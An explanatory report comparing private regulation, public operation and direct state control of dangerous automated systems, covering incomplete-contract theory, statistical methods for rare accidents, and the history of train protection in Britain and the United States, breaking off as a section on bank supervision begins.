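# Private regulation, public operation and direct state control of dangerous automated systems: the safety record of three models

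## The three models and how their safety records can be compared

Dangerous automated systems are machines and programs that act without waiting for human approval, where a mistake can kill people or do wide economic damage. Automatic train protection brakes a train when its driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. Missile-warning networks turn radar and satellite readings into alerts, driverless cars steer through traffic, and trading programs buy and sell faster than any supervisor can follow. The newest example is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

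Societies have governed dangerous automated systems in three main ways. Under the regulated-private model, private firms own and run the system, and a public regulator sets and enforces safety rules. Under the public-operation model, a public agency or state-owned company provides the service, whether or not an outside body regulates it. Under direct state control, the government decides who may build, hold, use or release the technology, whoever owns it.

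Wilson and Richardson, in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation*, describe governments as constantly choosing between regulating an industry and owning firms in it. The traditional argument for public ownership of electric power was that public producers would charge less and their rates would give regulators a yardstick for judging private rates. Economic regulation sets rules about prices, entry and service. Safety regulation sets rules to prevent harm, and an industry can have strict safety rules without price controls.

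### Four questions

Arrangements differ in who owns the system, who runs it, who writes the safety rules, and who can order it stopped. In a simple case of regulated private operation, a firm owns and runs the system, a regulator writes the rules, and either can stop it.

The owner of a system may not be the one who runs it or decides whether it stops. A state can own a prison and sell a company the right to run it for some years. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) treats this arrangement as private while the contract lasts, because the company makes the decisions that the contract leaves open. Similarly, if the owner of a private power station wants to shut it during a fuel shortage and a ministry orders it to keep running, the shares and staff stay private, but the plant is under direct state control on the question of stopping until the order lapses.

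In a city metro with no outside regulator, the transport authority owns the trains, employs the staff, writes the rule book and is the only body that can halt the service. If the city then sets up an independent inspectorate with power to close a line, the metro is still a public operation, but the authority is no longer the only body that can stop it.

A regulator with the legal authority to stop an automated system may still be unable to stop it in time, because grounding a fleet may take days and the fleet can do damage in seconds.

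### The case against private owners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, three economists, built the standard model of why private owners might skimp. A manager runs a facility and a government pays for the service. Their contract has gaps, because nobody can list in advance every situation that might arise, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in the gaps. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into raising quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Quality work adds β(i), net of what it costs. Society does best when the last unit of each kind of effort returns exactly one unit of net benefit:

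c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private owner needs nobody's permission to cut costs and bears none of the loss in quality. To get paid for an improvement, though, the owner must negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. The owner's conditions are therefore

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The damage term b′ has dropped out, so the private owner cuts too much, and the factor of a half means too little effort on quality. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, which brings the damage back into the reckoning. But this manager gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can hire a replacement and keep the idea. With λ, between 0 and 1, for the part of the gain that depends on keeping the manager, the conditions become

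(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

Suppose a cut in maintenance saves $1 million and does $900,000 of harm to the public, so society gains $100,000. A private owner would put up to $1 million of effort into finding that cut, while a public manager would put in at most $50,000.

The result is more favorable to private ownership than its reputation suggests. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower, because the private owner works harder at both cutting costs and making improvements. Public ownership is clearly better only when cost-cutting does great damage and either improvement matters little or public employees have nearly as much reason to pursue it. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy amounts to an incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to safety rules, which leave some situations uncovered.

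Two of the model's assumptions fit dangerous machinery badly. The first is that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that it could, but set that possibility aside. A skipped inspection that leads to a crash is an example, and it strengthens the argument against leaving the decision to the owner. The second assumption is that both sides can see the loss of quality, even if neither could prove it in court. When accidents are rare, quite possibly nobody notices it.

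*The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compares public and private ambulances in Stockholm County. Patients there are assigned to one or the other more or less by chance, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The contracts with private firms covered response time but not mortality. Private ambulances cost less and did better on response time, but their patients' risk of death within three years was 1.4 per cent higher, probably because the firms used cheaper staff. This fits what the theory predicts when cost-cutting outweighs improvement, though the evidence comes from one service in one county.

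Hart and colleagues also use the model to explain why nobody proposes to privatise nuclear weapons. A company that held them could threaten to use them, or to withhold them in an emergency, unless the government paid. A general could do the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a company to breach its contract, which might be too late. Because this argument depends on who can intervene early, it bears on direct state control more than on public services in general.

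### The case against public operators

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal made the opposing case in their 1977 essay, *Can the government regulate itself?* They start from the point that one public agency often has to change the behaviour of another, which is difficult even when agencies are efficient and open to change. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, groups their reasons into four obstacles.

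A regulator can end a private company's contract or take the company to court, but it doesn't control another agency's funding, staff or structure. The federal government can use Medicare payments to put pressure on private hospitals, for example, but not on Veterans Administration hospitals, which have their own appropriation. Public bodies also have missions that compete with the rules they are supposed to follow. The Boston Housing Authority defended its abysmal record on housing-code violations by pointing to its duty to keep rents low. An agency under pressure can also find allies elsewhere in government, and Wilson and Rachal thought that the separation of powers kept judges out of such disputes.

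*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) recasts this as a comparison of compliance costs and penalties. A firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to win political support for the money. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and closure is rarely a credible threat, since the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy. A public agency may also get the law changed. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over environmental law at its Tellico Dam, it got an exemption through legislation. Wilson and Rachal had earlier concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

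Koppell's main objection is that all their examples were public bodies. Without private examples for comparison, the evidence would equally support the view that government can't regulate anybody. His own pilot study, which coded existing case studies of both kinds, found no dramatic differences, although public bodies did stand out in the culture of their relationship with regulators and in the role of the courts. Konisky and Teodoro later compared the two on a large scale and found that public bodies broke clean-air and drinking-water law more often than private firms. These were breaches of environmental rules, which may or may not be correlated with accidents.

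According to a World Bank account of regulatory capture, private firms divert regulators from protecting consumers by promising them personal rewards for favourable treatment. The economist George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that regulation can protect the market share of dominant firms. Railways in the United States, for instance, backed the first Interstate Commerce Act because price discrimination was undermining their cartels. It's less clear how far this idea extends from economic regulation to safety, since a crash may damage a firm's reputation and lose it customers. Public agencies can also capture regulators. Konisky and Teodoro point out that regulators may see a public agency's managers as fellow public servants, or depend on the agency for essential services.

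### Why accident counts mislead

Both theories allow for either model to be safer, so the question has to be settled with evidence. Counting disasters under each model is a poor way to compare them because it ignores how many plants each one runs. Suppose private firms run 900 plants and public bodies run 100, all with the same accident rate. A list of notable accidents will contain about nine private failures for every public one, and a reader who doesn't know the number of plants will blame private ownership. Case studies have a similar weakness, because researchers seldom write them about well-run agencies where little goes wrong.

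Technology also improves under every kind of owner. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, reports that the reliability of nuclear power plants has trended upwards worldwide since the 1970s. Reliability is not the same as safety, but if safety has followed a similar trend, a country that changed the ownership of its plants partway through that period would have seen better safety figures afterwards even if the change had no effect on safety.

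A public operator's worse safety record may come from the job it has taken on, because systems are not assigned to owners at random. Konisky and Teodoro note that public agencies may be providers of last resort and face harder conditions than their private counterparts. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, the state keeps nuclear weapons because they are so dangerous.

### Before and after, with a control group

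Where chance has not assigned the owners, researchers often turn to difference-in-differences. The method needs a group that went through some change, such as plants that a state sold, and a control group that did not. In words, the formula in *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

where each term is an average. The control group's change stands in for what would have happened to the sold plants without the sale. If the sold plants were always riskier by a fixed amount, that difference cancels out, and so does any technical progress that both groups shared equally.

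This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the sale, both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) describes the assumption as untestable, since nobody can observe what would have happened at the sold plants if they had not been sold. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the sale. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) treats that check as a minimum. It requires more than one observation from before the change.

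The estimated effect of a sale can also depend on whether the analyst measures changes in counts or percentages. Suppose incidents fall from eight a year to four at the sold plants, and from four to two at the unsold plants. Subtracting one fall from the other suggests that the sale prevented two incidents a year. But incidents halved in both groups, so a comparison of percentages shows no effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes the same point about wages and their logarithms, and *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that this dependence on scale makes it hard for parallel trends to be uncontroversial. The problem is worse when accidents are rare, because a group with hardly any accidents has little room to improve.

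Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, applied the method to American reactors that utilities sold to independent producers and found that safety improved. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects problems in the data and finds a much smaller effect. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, according to LSE's summary of Hausman's work (2014).

### What a clean record can prove

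For the worst kinds of accident, the count is often zero. Medical researchers similarly use the rule of three when no patient in a trial suffers a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if none of *n* patients suffers the harm, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. With 1,250 patients and no cases, the limit is 2.4 per 1,000.

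The rule also works for hours of operation. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of none in *N* hours is e^(−rN). The bound is the rate at which a record with no accidents has a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so r ≈ 3/N.

If 100 driverless trains each run 5,000 hours a year and have no fatal accidents in two years, *N* is one million hours and the bound is three fatal accidents per million hours. If the human-driven trains they replaced had one fatal accident per million hours, the new trains could still be almost three times as dangerous. The old trains would have had a 37 per cent chance of running the same hours without a fatal accident. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new trains are no worse than the old, the operator would need three million hours, or six years, without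 a fatal accident. Showing that they are ten times safer would take 60 years without one.

An accident-free record sets an upper bound on the accident rate, which falls as operating time accumulates but never reaches zero. After N years without an accident, the bound is about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. A system of which only one exists accumulates experience very slowly, so forty years without a catastrophe is still compatible with a risk of 7.5 per cent a year. A single accident is weaker evidence than headlines suggest, because it raises the bound only to about 4.7/N.

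The calculation is also valid only if the hours are comparable and someone would have noticed an accident. A major software update may in effect produce a different machine, so the earlier hours count for less. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly and for how long investigators looked for harm. The same questions apply when a transport authority investigates itself. Researchers can get larger numbers by counting less serious events, as Hausman did with emergency shutdowns and fires, but they must then assume that whatever reduces small failures also reduces catastrophic ones.

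### The ten cases

The ten cases below each involve an automated system that can do serious harm. They differ in who owns the system, who runs it, who writes the rules and who can stop it. The cases were chosen deliberately, not at random, so counting how often each model does best would mean little. Railways and nuclear power offer the best comparisons because similar technology has operated under different models. Public ownership of frontier AI offers the weakest because it has no safety record, only proposals to assess.

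| Case | Model it tests |
|---|---|
| Railways and train protection | Regulated-private against public operation |
| Banks, insurers and automated trading | Regulated-private, with continuous supervision |
| Passenger aircraft and air traffic control | Regulated-private for the maker, public operation for the controllers |
| Driverless cars | Regulated-private, with permits and crash reporting |
| Metros and utilities | Public operation |
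| Nuclear weapons and missile warning | Direct state control, with the state as owner and operator |
| Nuclear power | All three |
| Frontier AI under laws, auditors and voluntary commitments | Regulated-private |
| Frontier AI under government orders | Direct state control of privately owned systems |
| Frontier AI in public ownership | Public operation, as a proposal |

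## Railways: train protection under private and state ownership

Britain and the United States both took decades to fit their main lines with equipment that stops a train when its driver makes a mistake. Europeans call it automatic train protection (ATP), and Americans call it positive train control (PTC). Most American track belongs to private freight companies, which share it with passenger trains run largely by public agencies. Britain's network belonged to state-owned British Rail until the government broke it up and sold it in the mid-1990s, and it is now returning to public ownership. Because the equipment does much the same job in both countries, comparing their histories helps separate the effect of ownership from the effect of law.

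Engineers first dealt with signallers' mistakes through interlocking, which connects signals and points so that nobody can set two conflicting routes. Drivers' mistakes proved harder to prevent. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) counts 224 fatal collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. Of the 167 with a known cause, about half began with a driver passing a red signal (61) or going too fast (23). Any one driver hardly ever misses a red signal, but a large network has so many drivers that one eventually will.

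### Early American mandates

In the 1880s, American brakemen coupled freight cars by standing between them and guiding an iron link into a socket as the cars met. To slow a train, they ran along the roofs turning hand brakes. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and air brakes that the driver could work from the locomotive. The railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, later extended the deadline to 1900.

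Coupling accidents fell from roughly 11,000 a year in the early 1890s to between 2,000 and 3,000 a year in the early 1900s, and deaths from coupling fell by more than half. But more railway workers died in 1907 than in 1893, because traffic had grown and the law did not cover most other hazards.

The Commission turned to drivers' errors in 1922, when it ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stops or train control on at least one passenger division each. It issued a second order in 1924 but within a few years stopped extending the requirement. In 1947, after a collision at Naperville, Illinois, killed 45 people, it required automatic protection or signals inside the cab wherever trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more. Many railroads responded by limiting their trains to 79 miles per hour.

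From the late 1960s, pressure for train control came from accident investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot require them. Sumwalt (2018), then its chairman, told Congress that the first accident in the Board's files that train control would have prevented was a 1969 collision at Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. By January 2021, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, the Board had investigated 154 such accidents, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883, and had issued 82 recommendations. *Trains* reported that James Hall, a former chairman, blamed the delay on a "tombstone mentality". But the deaths averaged about six a year, and regulators had repeatedly rejected the technology as poor value for money.

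### How positive train control stops a train

PTC is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. An onboard computer stores the train's length, weight and braking power, and a map of the route with its speed limits, gradients, signals and switches. It works out the train's position from satellite signals, wheel rotation or transponders on the track. It receives the state of the signals and switches ahead, and any temporary speed limits, by radio.

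The computer then finds the next place where the train must stop or slow down and calculates the distance the train needs to do so:

d = vt + (v² − u²)/2a

Here *v* is the train's speed, *u* is the speed allowed at the target (zero at a red signal), *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect, and *a* is the rate at which they slow the train. Calculating *d* for every speed gives a braking curve, which shows the highest speed at each distance from the target that still lets the train slow to *u* in time.

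A freight train travelling at 22 metres per second (about 49 miles per hour) covers 220 metres before its brakes act, if they take ten seconds to do so. If the brakes then slow it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it needs another 1,210 metres to stop, or 1,430 metres in all. On a 1 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of the braking force, and the total distance grows to roughly 2,640 metres. Real systems add a safety margin because the train's weight, the state of its brakes and the grip of the rails are never known exactly. If the margin is too large, trains brake early and the line carries fewer of them.

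As a train approaches a curve, its onboard computer warns the engineer to slow down. If the engineer doesn't slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes before the train exceeds the speed limit. Someone in a control centre may not notice a missed signal until it's too late to act, so often only the equipment on the train can stop it.

PTC does not protect against a car stuck on a level crossing or a failing wheel bearing. An overheated bearing probably caused the 2023 derailment of a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials in eastern Ohio, and Carrier Management (2023) notes that the system isn't designed to prevent that kind of crash.

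### Chatsworth and the 2008 law

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. A public authority owned the commuter service, Metrolink, and hired a private contractor to drive its trains, so the accident can't be attributed to one kind of ownership.

A collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, had already killed nine people in 2005. Within weeks of the Chatsworth collision, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. The Federal Railroad Administration, the present safety regulator, estimated the cost over 20 years at $13.2 billion and the safety benefits at $674 million, or about five cents of benefit for each dollar spent. The regulator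 wrote that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC".

The investigators' count of deaths supports the regulator's arithmetic. At the official value of $6 million per death avoided, preventing all 305 deaths in the NTSB's files would be worth about $1.8 billion, or 14 per cent of the cost of the system. Preventing injuries would add to that, but the deaths occurred over half a century. Excluding trespassers, level crossings accounted for 89 per cent of American railway deaths in the 2000s, while collisions and derailments elsewhere accounted for only about 3 per cent.

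Railroads missed the 2015 deadline for installing positive train control (PTC). CNN (2019) reported that they cited expense and technical difficulties and repeatedly obtained more time. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a curve at twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Another Amtrak train derailed on a curve at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 because it was going too fast, and three people died. PTC would have prevented both derailments, but it wasn't working at either site.

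Congress moved the general deadline for positive train control (PTC) to the end of 2018 and allowed a further extension to the end of 2020 for railroads that could show progress. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Amtrak and the largest freight railroads had to have PTC running, or in approved trials on trains in service, on most of the territory or route miles where it was required. Smaller railroads could qualify with trials on a single territory.

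On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. According to Luczak's *100% PTC*, the law covered 41 railroads: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller lines. The same law bound public and private operators, and both groups needed the extensions. Most of the commuter railroads are public bodies, and Amtrak is under federal control.

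### British Rail's promise

In December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. A wiring fault had left a signal showing clear when it should have been red. ATP would not have prevented the accident, because it would have acted on the same false information. But Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, considered risk across the whole railway. *Evaluating train protection systems*, by Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), records that he called for ATP on a large part of the network within five years, with priority for the busiest lines.

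British Rail intended to install automatic train protection everywhere and set up pilot schemes on the Chiltern and Great Western lines. By 1994 the pilots had shown that the technology worked but cost far more than the inquiry had expected. Meanwhile, the government had decided to privatise the railway. British Rail's board told the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways that tight money and an uncertain future had delayed the work.

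In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, rejected automatic train protection (ATP) for the whole network. According to his written answer in Hansard (1995), the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3 per cent of deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the track in 1994, advised that the costs far outweighed the benefits. The Health and Safety Commission agreed, and thought other investments would save more lives. Mawhinney kept the pilot schemes running, accepted that ATP might be justified on some lines, and backed it for new high-speed routes. He also described a cheaper project to brake trains that approached red signals too fast.

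The state still owned both British Rail and Railtrack, which held the track, when he turned down ATP. Investors didn't buy Railtrack until May 1996. But privatisation was already under way, and Riddington and colleagues blame it for the delay. A government preparing to sell a railway might well have been reluctant to add a large safety cost, although the official analysis gave ministers a reason to refuse ATP regardless of who owned the railway.

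### What each death avoided would cost

The official figures, as Evans sets them out, put the cost of ATP at £482 million over 20 years. It would avoid £32 million of damage and disruption and £25 million of deaths and injuries. The government valued one death avoided at £784,000, so £25 million represents the equivalent of about 32 deaths. The net cost of each was

(482 − 32) ÷ (25 ÷ 0.784) = 450 ÷ 31.9 ≈ £14 million

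One estimate put the cost of train protection at roughly £14 million per life saved, 18 times the official value. A second estimate, from StrategicRISK, assumes a higher total cost of £750 million and about 50 lives saved, and also comes to roughly £14 million per life. Christian Wolmar, a journalist, reported in 1995 that the benchmark for railway safety spending was £1 million to £2 million per life saved.

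Evans gives the same kinds of figures for PTC and for the cheaper British equipment, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), so the calculation can be done for all three systems.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over 20 years | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Value of deaths and injuries avoided | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Damage and disruption avoided | £32m | £40m | $201m |
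| Official value of one death avoided | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6m |
| Safety benefit per unit of cost | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Net cost per equivalent death avoided | £14m | £11m | $165m |

These figures count injuries as fractions of a death. The ATP estimate discounts future benefits at 8 per cent a year, so deaths prevented later count for much less, while the TPWS figures use no discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, ATP benefits spread evenly over 20 years would be worth about half as much again, but the ratio would rise only to about 0.18. Evans also thinks the 1994 cost estimate for ATP was too low.

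Riddington and colleagues object to how British Rail treated catastrophes. British Rail's 1994 report noted that the worst ATP-preventable accident to date, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people, and that one ten times worse was easy to imagine. The analysis left out such disasters because there was no agreed way to value them. In the accident data that Riddington and colleagues assembled, three of the 480 accidents account for nearly 30 per cent of all casualties, so leaving out the extremes can make a large difference.

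They instead simulated a single busy route, from London Paddington to Didcot, 1,000 times. In each run, the number of accidents each year and the severity of each were random. Under the assumptions they considered most likely, the average was a net benefit of £10.8 million, while the median was a loss of £0.6 million, because most runs contained no disaster and the few that did pulled up the average. Benefits exceeded costs in 47.9 per cent of runs, slightly less than the "over 50%" claimed in the paper's abstract. With British Rail's 8 per cent discount rate and a value of life of £1 million, the share fell to 9.9 per cent.

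Their work makes a reasonable case for ATP on a crowded line into London, where the pilot had already installed equipment on the track, but not for fitting it across the network. Two later crashes, in which trains passed red signals, killed 38 people in total. Counting the prevention of all 38 deaths as a benefit, at the official 1994 value, would raise the network-wide scheme's ratio of benefits to costs from 0.12 to about 0.18.

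British law could in principle have required more than this arithmetic did. Railway operators must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 Appeal Court ruling, they can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Evans points out that courts then had no proper valuation of a life. The coal miner's widow in the 1949 case received £984, worth about £27,000 in 2009, when the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million. Whether a ratio of 0.12 counted as gross disproportion was a matter of judgement. In 1995 Railtrack's director of safety told the Chief Inspecting Officer that the company had no legal duty to provide ATP if it wasn't reasonably practicable.

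### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and the cheaper system

In September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had equipment from the automatic train protection (ATP) pilot scheme, but it was switched off, and a simpler warning device was also out of use. No regulation then required the operator to run trains with ATP working.

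In August 1999 ministers made regulations that required ATP where reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003. Railtrack had already decided to adopt TPWS. According to Riddington and colleagues, Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65 per cent of accidents at red signals for about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP. A minister later gave the industry's updated estimate that TPWS would remove over 80 per cent of the risk that ATP could prevent (Hansard, 2002). TPWS cost more than Railtrack had expected. Evans puts the cost at £550 million, which is higher than British Rail's original estimate for ATP, although the two figures use different prices and discounting.

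TPWS checks a train's speed at selected places before a signal, rather than calculating a continuous braking curve. At each place, two radio loops lie between the rails. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time is up, the brakes come on. With loops 18 metres apart and a timer of one second, for example, the limit is 18 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red. A very fast train may still run too far past the signal, which is the main weakness of TPWS compared with ATP.

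On 5 October 1999, before the new equipment was in place, a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington, and the train collided head-on with an express, killing 31 people. Thompsons Solicitors report that it was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed the signal, SN109, at red. A 1998 study for Thames Trains had concluded that fitting ATP to its trains wasn't worth the cost. Riddington and colleagues later simulated a longer route that included this one.

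A joint inquiry led by Lord Cullen and John Uff then recommended going well beyond TPWS, with full ATP by 2008 on every route with trains faster than 160 kilometres per hour, as reported in Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The industry replied in 2002 that an accelerated programme would cost £75 million per life saved, because TPWS would already have prevented most of the accidents. It also claimed that disruption would push passengers onto the roads and cause more deaths overall. A review for the Health and Safety Executive, *Train Protection*, agreed that the timetable was wrong but found serious errors in the industry's economics. The government dropped the 2008 deadline. Evans and a colleague later studied the shift to roads that a similar measure would cause if higher fares paid for it, and found that the shift would have little effect on overall safety.

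Britain's railways installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) across the network in 2002 and 2003. Before that, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade caused by drivers passing red signals. Evans found no fatal accident that automatic train protection (ATP) could have prevented between the installation of TPWS and early 2012. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) found no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns of any kind from 2008 to 2019. At the old rate, the chance of 16 years without a fatal accident at a red signal is e^(−6.4), or about one in 600. If other improvements had already halved the rate, the chance would be about 4 per cent. TPWS very probably accounts for much of the improvement.

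Even full train protection depends on the wheels gripping the rails. The line through Talerddig in Wales has the modern European form of ATP. In October 2024 a train slid past its stopping point there and hit another train, and one passenger died.

### Hatfield and the return to public ownership

Four people died when an express derailed at Hatfield, north of London, in October 2000. A rail had broken under the train, so neither ATP nor TPWS would have helped. According to the Evatt Foundation, engineers knew the rail was cracked and were due to replace it a month after the crash, because Railtrack and its contractors had failed to agree on an earlier time during the busy summer. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told MPs that performance and safety were in conflict. The Hatfield case is much closer to the cost-cutting that Hart and colleagues expect of private owners than the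 ATP decision is.

Railtrack also had a conflicting role in regulation. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) explains that Railtrack approved the safety plans of the train companies that paid to use its track, while the state's Railway Inspectorate approved Railtrack's own. From 2000 the Inspectorate approved both. The Inspectorate's staff grew from about 35 in the 1980s to about 70 just before privatisation and 200 by 2006.

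After Hatfield, Railtrack imposed speed restrictions across the country while it looked for more cracks. Repairs and compensation drained its finances. When the government refused further support in October 2001, the company went into administration, a form of insolvency. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002, and official statisticians reclassified it as a public sector body in 2014.

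Private companies continued to run most passenger trains for much longer. The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 made public operation the default in Great Britain as existing contracts end, and South Western Railway was the first operator to transfer under it, in May 2025. As of late 2026, the transfers are still under way and are due to finish by the end of 2027. The government plans to combine Network Rail and the passenger operators in a new public body, Great British Railways. Freight operators and the companies that lease out most passenger trains remain private.

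### Did privatisation change the accident rate?

Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove persuaded many people that privatisation had made the railway dangerous. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested the claim with accident records from 1967 to 2003. He assumed that accidents happen at random around an average rate that changes steadily over time:

λ = a × k × e^(bt)

Here λ is the expected number of accidents in a year, *k* is the distance trains travelled that year, *a* sets the overall level and *b* is the yearly trend. Evans estimated *a* and *b* from the British Rail years alone. He then extended the curve past 1994 to estimate how many accidents would have happened if British Rail had kept improving at the same pace. For fatal collisions and derailments, that pace was 5 per cent a year.

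| Type of accident after privatisation | Actual | Expected | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as track workers | 209 | 319 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| All significant train accidents | 915 | 1,146 | −231 | 55 |

A difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The differences for accidents to individuals and for significant train accidents are well above that threshold, and in both cases the privatised railway did better than expected. Evans argues that the figures are strong evidence against the view that privatisation made accidents more frequent, but doesn't claim that it caused the improvement.

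That conclusion is fair for the common accidents but too strong for the rare ones. There were nine fatal collisions and derailments, and with a standard error of five, the difference from the expected number could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12 fewer to about 8 more. That range includes a rise of three-quarters. Deaths in these accidents were higher than expected, at 59 against 39.6, mainly because of Ladbroke Grove, but with a standard error of 28.9, chance could easily account for the difference.

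Wolmar argued in a 2001 book that neither Ladbroke Grove nor Hatfield would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but points out that it leaves out other accidents that might have happened under British Rail, whose victims nobody can identify. This is a good answer to a count of individual disasters, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a change in maintenance contracts created a new kind of risk, because a model of total accidents doesn't separate their causes.

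The study also has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of privatisation from the effects of other changes after 1994. For example, the Inspectorate grew, which may have prevented accidents that privatisation would otherwise have caused. The study found no measurable harm from private ownership with a stronger regulator, but it did not test private ownership without one.

Evans found a similar pattern in Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. The new companies had 331 train accidents up to 2006, compared with 452 expected, though the difference was just within the range of chance. These totals count every accident once, however serious. In 2005 a commuter train run by one of the privatised companies took a curve too fast at Amagasaki, and 107 people died. The track there lacked equipment to enforce the speed limit.

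American evidence suggests that a private railway's finances affect its safety. In the 1960s, when federal regulators controlled prices, struggling railroads cut investment in their track, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Safety improved after deregulation around 1980. Ian Savage, an economist whose work Evans reviews, attributes this partly to healthier finances and partly to stronger safety enforcement, which made the railroads spend some of their new income on track and trains.

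### Why the equipment arrived when it did

British Rail and the ministers behind it refused to fit train protection, although a public owner should have fitted it sooner if private owners neglect safety because they don't bear the full cost of accidents. Their refusal was consistent with the official calculations, which put the cost of train protection far above its benefits even with the harm to passengers and staff included.

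Comparisons with the rest of Europe seem more favourable to state ownership. In 2009, according to Evans, ATP covered 99 per cent of track in the Netherlands, 92.4 per cent in Italy, 90 per cent in Germany and 47.2 per cent in France, all countries where the state owned the main networks. In Britain it covered 4.2 per cent. But the British figure leaves out TPWS and mostly reflects a decision made before the sale. State-owned railways can install expensive safety equipment if governments are willing to pay for it, as several of these governments were.

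A binding mandate fits the timing in Britain and the United States better than ownership does. British Rail's promise to install train protection after the Clapham crash had no legal deadline and lapsed within six years. The 1999 regulations set a deadline, which a largely private industry met. Private American railroads did not install PTC across their networks until Congress required it, and both public and private railroads then finished five years late.

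The details of each mandate mattered too. The 1922 order covered only parts of the network, and railroads could avoid the 1947 rule by running trains one mile per hour slower. The 2008 law set a deadline for technology that wasn't ready. The British regulations required a simpler device, TPWS, which was nearly available. Because Railtrack already meant to install it, it's hard to say how much the regulations added. Railtrack might have fitted TPWS without them, though probably not everywhere by the end of 2003.

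Legal mandates explain how train protection equipment finally reached the whole network, but in both Britain and the United States it took fatal crashes to produce them. The British regulations followed Southall, and the American law followed Graniteville and Chatsworth.

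## Banks, insurers and automated trading: private firms under continuous supervision

Financial regulators supervise a firm for as long as it stays open. They read its internal papers, question its managers and tell them what to fix. Train protection, by contrast, reached the railways through one-off mandates, in which a government set a deadline and the companies fitted the equipment. A failing bank or a runaway trading program seldom kills anyone, but it can destroy savings, interrupt payments and bring down other firms within days or minutes.

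### How bank supervision works

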